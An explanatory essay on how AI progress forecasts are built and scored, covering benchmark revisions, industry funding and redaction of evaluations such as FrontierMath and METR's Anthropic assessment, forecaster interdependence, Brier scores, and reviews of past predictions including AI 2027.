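This affected forecasts. In April, the AI Futures Project listed the switch to version 1.1 and a shorter doubling time as separate reasons for moving to earlier dates, but the shorter doubling time rested partly on version 1.1's faster trend. A better measurement is a good reason to change a forecast, but the switch revised the scores of existing models and did not show that newer models were improving faster. Three newly tested models had continued the fast trend, which gave the AI Futures Project separate evidence of faster improvement.

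Seven models are too few to estimate the stretch precisely. Leaving out one model at a time gives slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. The 165-day doubling time becomes 162 days at one end of Costa's interval and 119 days at the other, so the change of tasks may have had almost no effect or a large one. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a slope of 1.1 would take about 31 models tested on both versions.

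How two tests compare can also depend on the scale used for their scores. Costa compared six models on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder test derived from it. On the scale implied by Epoch AI's S-shaped curve, the slope relating the two sets of scores is 0.976, close to the 1 expected if MMLU-Pro were harder by a fixed amount. With raw percentages, the slope is 1.312. As one remedy, Costa suggests running a fixed panel of open-weight models on every new version of a test, because a company can't withdraw those models.

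### Who pays for the evidence and who can withhold it

AI companies fund some of the measurements of their own models, and they control access to others. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out Epoch AI's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It can see all the problems and the solutions to all but 50. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

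Epoch also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only ahead of OpenAI's o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them. Many of the contributing mathematicians did not know these details, although the agreement allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was paying. In the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

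Outsiders can't check a verbal agreement, but the 50 held-back solutions allow a partial test. If a model does much worse on those problems than on the rest, its developer has probably used the other solutions. If a model's true score is 50%, chance typically shifts its result on 50 problems by about 7 percentage points, so the test would detect a large advantage but could miss a small one. The Decoder quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, as saying he believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but that Epoch could not vouch for it before running this test.

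OpenAI's access probably explains little of the overall rise in FrontierMath scores. Anthropic presumably had no such access, yet its Claude Fable 5 scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the hardest problems.

Google DeepMind helped to fund Ho and colleagues' work on combining benchmarks, and two of the five authors work there. The resulting ranking includes the company's own models, but it puts OpenAI's GPT-5 first. The code is public, so anyone who suspects bias can rerun the calculation.

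Outsiders cannot check whether the evidence in METR's assessment of Anthropic is independent, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR kept the right to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the removed material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's August report in October. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but removed nothing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four companies and found that the redactions did not matter to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. The November assessment had better terms than the October review, but readers saw less of the evidence. This may be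 because details of how a company speeds up its research are especially valuable to competitors. If so, forecasters should expect the best evidence on AI-driven acceleration to stay private.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. These rules are sensible, but an evaluator can follow them and still rely on the company for evidence. METR took no payment, but still had to work from data Anthropic had produced and a capability scale Anthropic had built.

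A committee of the British House of Commons has asked for the full version of METR's report. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf in a letter of December 4, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. If Anthropic agrees, a few more people will be able to judge METR's reasoning, but forecasters will still have to take it on trust.

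Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. Forecasters have the same problem. Without the redacted evidence, they can decide how much to trust METR but can't tell whether another competent team would have reached the same estimate.

### A small community

The forecasters are not fully independent of one another. Nikola Jurkovic helped build the timeline model for *AI 2027* and later co-wrote METR's October review of Anthropic. Cotra and Davidson both wrote long forecasting reports for Open Philanthropy, and Cotra has since joined METR. Thomas Kwa of METR, first author of the original time-horizon paper, built the simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model. Kwa's estimate of research speed uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, and Kokotajlo partly deferred to Greenblatt when choosing a doubling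 time for uplift.

This is normal in a small specialist field, and reading one another's drafts catches mistakes. But if three forecasters discuss a doubling time and all settle on about five months, they have not made three separate estimates. They would learn more from their agreement if each wrote down a number before hearing the others'.

They also share assumptions that are harder to see. Many of their models use effective compute to measure progress and assume that AI will automate coding before the rest of research. If either assumption is badly wrong, switching from one of these models to another will not reveal the error.

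Forecasters outside this circle have given much later dates, such as the superforecasters' median of 2047 for AGI. The superforecasters were forecasting a more demanding event, and their independence has not made them more accurate about AI so far. Still, their forecast shows that agreement on dates around 2030 is much less widespread than it looks from inside the community.

### Why the concentration is hard to avoid

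Good measurement is expensive. Epoch approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to pay for FrontierMath. A second programme on METR's scale would give forecasters a real check on the time horizon, but someone would have to pay for thousands of hours of work to measure what METR already measures.

METR also makes its work unusually easy to check. It publishes data and code, which outsiders have used to recalculate the horizons, and Costa says METR's careful records of its limitations and changes made the audit possible. Such reanalyses can reveal mistakes in the calculation, but not how models would do on tasks that METR never chose.

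To check whether the evidence is independent, forecasters need other people's tests. Costa points to the May 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It used statistical methods similar to Epoch's to combine results, but it ran the models with fixed software, limited how much text they could process, and included private tasks. Regular evaluations of this kind would be a valuable comparison because their funding and at least some of their tasks would be different.

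Revenue is another partial check, because a badly designed test does not change what customers pay. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This is consistent with faster AI progress, but the total would have accelerated even if each company had kept growing at its earlier rate. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. For example, if Anthropic starts with 10% of the two companies' revenue and they keep growing 10-fold and 3.5-fold a year, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

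### Questions to ask when several lines of evidence agree

- Where did each number first appear? Forecasts, newsletters and press reports that all go back to one METR assessment count as one source.
- Did anyone use one indicator to set the units of another? If so, they will tend to agree whether or not either is right.
- Do the indicators cover the same kind of work? A mathematics benchmark and a programming benchmark can both rise because developers have learned to train on problems with checkable answers.
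- Did a test change partway through the trend, and how many models took both versions?
- Who paid for the measurement, and who could have stopped its publication or removed part of it?
- Had the forecasters seen one another's numbers before giving their own?
- What result would have made the indicators disagree? If nobody can describe one that was reasonably likely, their agreement is very weak evidence.

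## Scoring forecasts against what happened

Comparing forecasts with what happened can reveal an error they all share, which comparing them with one another can't. No company has yet said that it has an Automated Coder, so most checks use nearer-term events, such as the best score on a benchmark a year after the forecast. Forecasters have usually underestimated these scores.

### The Brier score and calibration

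The usual measure of accuracy for probabilities is the Brier score. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI system that makes forecasts, defines it as the squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For *n* questions, it is the average:

Brier score = ((*p*₁ − *o*₁)² + … + (*pₙ* − *oₙ*)²) / *n*

A perfect forecaster scores 0, the worst possible score is 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

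Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people that provides a small example. Three of the questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the risk from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the score is

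(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

This is slightly worse than answering 50% every time, even though two of the three forecasts were on the right side of 50%. The 30% forecast contributes almost two-thirds of the total.

Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects to score 0.21 by saying 70% and a worse score, 0.25, by saying 90%.

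A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. About nine in ten results should also fall inside their 90% intervals. Calibration alone is not enough. If half of all product launches are late, someone who gives every launch a 50% chance of being late is perfectly calibrated but can't tell anyone which launches are more likely to be late.

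### Why nobody can score the big forecasts yet

A forecast of a single distant event can't be scored until the event happens or the deadline passes, and even then the score is weak evidence of whether the forecast was reasonable. In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year, as she recalled in March in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. If that doesn't happen, she will score 0.01, and someone who said 1% will score 0.0001. Both scores are excellent, and they don't show which probability was more reasonable. Judging that would take dozens of similar forecasts, but the first full automation of AI research can happen only once.

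In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* identifies no other AI company with an official timeline, and casts doubt on this one. The forecast will soon come due, but the quoted statement gives no probability, so it can't be given a Brier score, and people will probably disagree about whether a given model meets the description.

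### Steinhardt's contest

Benchmark scores are much easier to check. In August 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Forecasters predicted what the best scores on four benchmarks would be in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best model at the time scored 6.9%.

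The forecasters predicted a top score of 12.7% on MATH for June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%, according to *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022). They predicted 57.1% on MMLU, and the best model scored about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress on recognising actions in videos was somewhat faster than they expected, and progress on recognising images altered to fool the model was somewhat slower.

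Google's Minerva result came out on the day the question closed and raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50% in one step. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic, so the size of their error depends partly on luck. But they had also treated such a jump as nearly impossible.

Hypermind limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may explain part of the problem. But Steinhardt had also paid the Samotsvety team about $2,500 for a forecast with no such limit, and Minerva's 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of that team's forecast for 2026.

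Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he found that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters missed MMLU badly again, although Steinhardt had warned them. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, below the 74.2% he had estimated that combining two existing methods would give.

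He also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. The MATH record rose by 18 points, and he had predicted most of the sources of improvement, but he had forgotten that larger models are usually trained on more data. This kind of review is useful because two forecasts are too few to establish calibration, while a written argument contains many claims to check.

### Experts and superforecasters

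In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what then happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
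|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but even they gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. The same advances in language models raised all the scores, so these are not four independent tests.

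Both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, so neither was pessimistic about technology in general. Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions in the tournament.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and assuming the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was still no sign that the median beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities.

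### Backtesting a trend

Researchers can test an extrapolation method without waiting for the future by running a *backtest*, which means fitting the method to old data and checking it on later data. Epoch AI did this to compare trend lines for its index. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six methods. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups and predicted each later group from the ones before it.

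Two of the methods predicted a benchmark score directly, from training compute or from the release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score. One measure was Elo, a rating based on people's choices between two models' answers. The other was a single number that summarises many benchmarks, similar to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives typical errors in percentage points for the best models, calculated as the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses more weight.

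| Method | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

An error of 8 to 10 points is small enough to predict whether a model will solve a third or two-thirds of a benchmark, but too large to predict the month in which it will pass 90%. The error estimates are uncertain because few models in each group had set a record.

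Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores for January 2026. The survey of 421 people covered the same period, so the actual scores test both the formula's forecasts and the respondents' forecasts.

| Benchmark | Score before the forecasts | Formula | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 72% | 87% | 88% | 81% |
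| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | None | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | None | 40% | 41% |

The formula's typical error on the first two benchmarks was about 12 points, somewhat worse than the 9.5 in the backtest. It was slightly more accurate than the crowd on both. Its forecast for RE-Bench was far too low, partly because it assumed very simple software around the model and left out the gains from letting models reason for longer. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this omission might make their forecasts too conservative.

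Both the formula and the crowd predicted too high a score on SWE-bench Verified. Some respondents had argued that companies would train hard for this benchmark and that scores rise quickly in the middle of a benchmark's range. Epoch AI thinks both points were correct and is slightly puzzled that the score was not closer to 90%.

A backtest must predict later results using only earlier data. Ho and colleagues tested their conversion from benchmark scores to time horizons on models they had held out at random, so the fit could use later models to predict earlier ones. This checks whether the two measures agree, but not whether the method can forecast. Even a proper backtest may not show which curve to use for a long forecast. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four very different curves to version 1.1 of METR's results about equally well, so the problem that titotal found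 in the first version remains.

### Greenblatt and Cotra review their own forecasts

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt thought very fast progress that year was plausible, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt wrote that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without very large jumps. He cut his probability that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and his probability for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. A reader asked whether he was giving too much weight to a single release.

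His next forecast, that the horizon would double about every 170 days over the following two years, seems to have been too slow. Starting from GPT-5, that rate gives a horizon of roughly 11 hours by September 2026, or 18 hours with METR's later estimate for GPT-5. In METR's November figures, the best models' horizon was about a working week. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks, but that change alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than two-fold.

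Cotra made the opposite kind of correction. She had come third out of 421 in the survey about 2025. On January 14, 2026, she predicted what the best time horizon would be at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she raised this to a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

By early March, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. That was half of Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year, so her forecast would be right only if the horizon doubled just once in the remaining ten months. She called her forecasts for software "much too conservative". The 12-hour figure was very uncertain, so she relied more on the results behind it. Of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people over eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once. Her new guess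 for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

If the best horizon is now about 40 hours, it is at the 80th percentile of her January forecast and well below her March forecast. Her January median was too low, but the range around it has been more accurate than she expected, and she may have overcorrected in March. The measurement is too noisy for a precise score, because METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 alone contains her whole range from 15 to 40 hours.

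### Grading a scenario

*AI 2027* describes one possible course of events without attaching a probability to each step, so Lifland and Kokotajlo could not give it a Brier score. Instead, they compared how fast events happened with how fast the scenario predicted. For example, in the scenario OpenAI's valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. It actually reached that value in October, six months after publication, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

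In February 2026, the AI 2027 team estimated that the measurable quantities in its scenario had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace overall. OpenAI's revenue had reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, compared with a predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, compared with a predicted 85%. Most of the descriptive predictions had held up, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable and would struggle to find many users.

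The overall grade depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combine the results. They first averaged within categories such as benchmarks and revenue. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75% of the predicted pace, and taking their median gives 84%, though they considered both worse indicators. Progress on METR's time horizon was 66% of the predicted pace when compared with the graph they originally published, which contained an error, and 104% when compared with a typical run of the model.

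By July, more data had raised the preliminary estimate to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70 to 90%. Part of the improvement may come from a change in what they graded, because they had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and their large miss on SWE-bench Verified. There were also new misses, such as the scenario's prediction that the Chinese government would bring the country's AI projects together in mid-2026, which had not happened. The largest error was in predicting a survey measure of public concern about AI, which had barely risen.

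The group also uses the grade to forecast. In the scenario, AI automates coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027, starting about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, and the process would begin in late 2027. This assumes that progress continues at the same speed relative to the scenario, but that speed has changed. In February, the speed-up from using AI in research was among the quantities behind schedule. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues judged it to be five months ahead.

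### Whether frequent revision shows learning

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median arrival dates for AGI that the organization's two best-known forecasters have given in the past. AGI here means AI that can match or beat the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
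|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 (early in the year for Kokotajlo, July for Lifland) | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In November 2026, the group gave a 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028. Lifland's median in January had been seven years later than that date. The newer forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, but that assumption can't account for most of the change.

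The best defence of these revisions is that the forecasters recorded reasons for many of them. Lifland moved his date from 2060 to 2050 in July 2022 because he had "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU", and scoring is meant to prompt this kind of revision. A forecaster who kept the same date through Minerva, GPT-4 and METR's report on Anthropic would have been ignoring evidence. In 2025 AI Futures Project moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier, so it was not simply looking for reasons to expect AI sooner.

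Revisions in both directions are also a good sign because they are harder to predict. If forecasters can tell that their next revision will probably be towards an earlier date, they should make it now. Lifland's recorded median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031, which suggests that he reacted too little to each piece of news.

Forecasters can also react too much. For a calibrated forecaster who starts at probability *p*, the squared changes up to the final answer should add up to *p* × (1 − *p*) on average, or 0.25 for a start at 50%. If someone goes from 50% to 20%, then to 70% and back to 30%, the squared changes add up to 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.5, twice the average, before anyone knows the answer. One forecast can exceed the average by chance, but a forecaster who does this on many questions is reacting to noise. The AI Futures Project publishes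 whole distributions, so someone could apply this test to its forecasts.

The objection is that a date was never well supported if it could move four years later and then at least four years earlier within about twenty months. Some of the changes came from rebuilding the model, with little new evidence about AI. The August model's forecasts were also overconfident. If the speed-up that the group inferred in November is real, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, which gave it less than a 4% chance, has a Brier score of at least 0.92 on it.

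Both arguments are right, one about the forecast's range and the other about its median. Lifland's December 2025 range for the Automated Coder ran from mid-2027 at 10% to 2085 at 90%. A later move to 2027 or 2028 is within that range or close to its edge, so the range had described his uncertainty fairly well. The median gave a false impression of precision. News coverage made this worse in January 2026, when the Guardian and other papers reported a delay after comparing the scenario's most likely year with the new model's central estimate. A change of a year or two in a median therefore deserves little weight, and a better test is whether new medians keep landing outside the old ranges.

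### From benchmark scores to milestones

A good record of predicting benchmark scores shows that a forecaster can extend a trend, but not that they know which score corresponds to a milestone. In the survey about 2025, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. People disagree about dates partly because they disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades because he thinks benchmarks are weaker evidence of how close general AI is.

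In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks to humanity. Those views were about catastrophe rather than when advanced AI will arrive, and they covered more than AI. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that the best short-term forecasters agree about the distant future.

RE-Bench shows that AI can score highly on a benchmark without reaching the corresponding real-world milestone. METR designed it to track the automation of AI research, and a score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts. The best model reached 1.13 in 2025, almost exactly as the survey had predicted, yet no company had automated its AI research. Like most test tasks, RE-Bench's problems are much tidier than real work.

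AI's practical importance can also grow faster than one would expect from benchmark scores. The same 421 people expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey used an outdated starting figure, which explains some of the error, but tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion. The pattern is especially clear in software. SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the five benchmarks where the crowd overestimated progress, yet Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning over $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release.

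An earlier review on Open Philanthropy's website found nearly the reverse. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated other signs of progress, including computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The reviewer doubted that some of these other signs had much to do with AI. The relationship between errors on benchmarks and errors on economic effects has changed, so a forecaster can't correct a milestone date by the amount they misjudged last year's scores.

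Milestones with precise criteria are more promising. The gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad was a single event that people had argued about for years. The experts who forecast MATH and MMLU scores more accurately also gave it a higher probability. More forecasts of this kind can be scored in 2030. One tournament question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.
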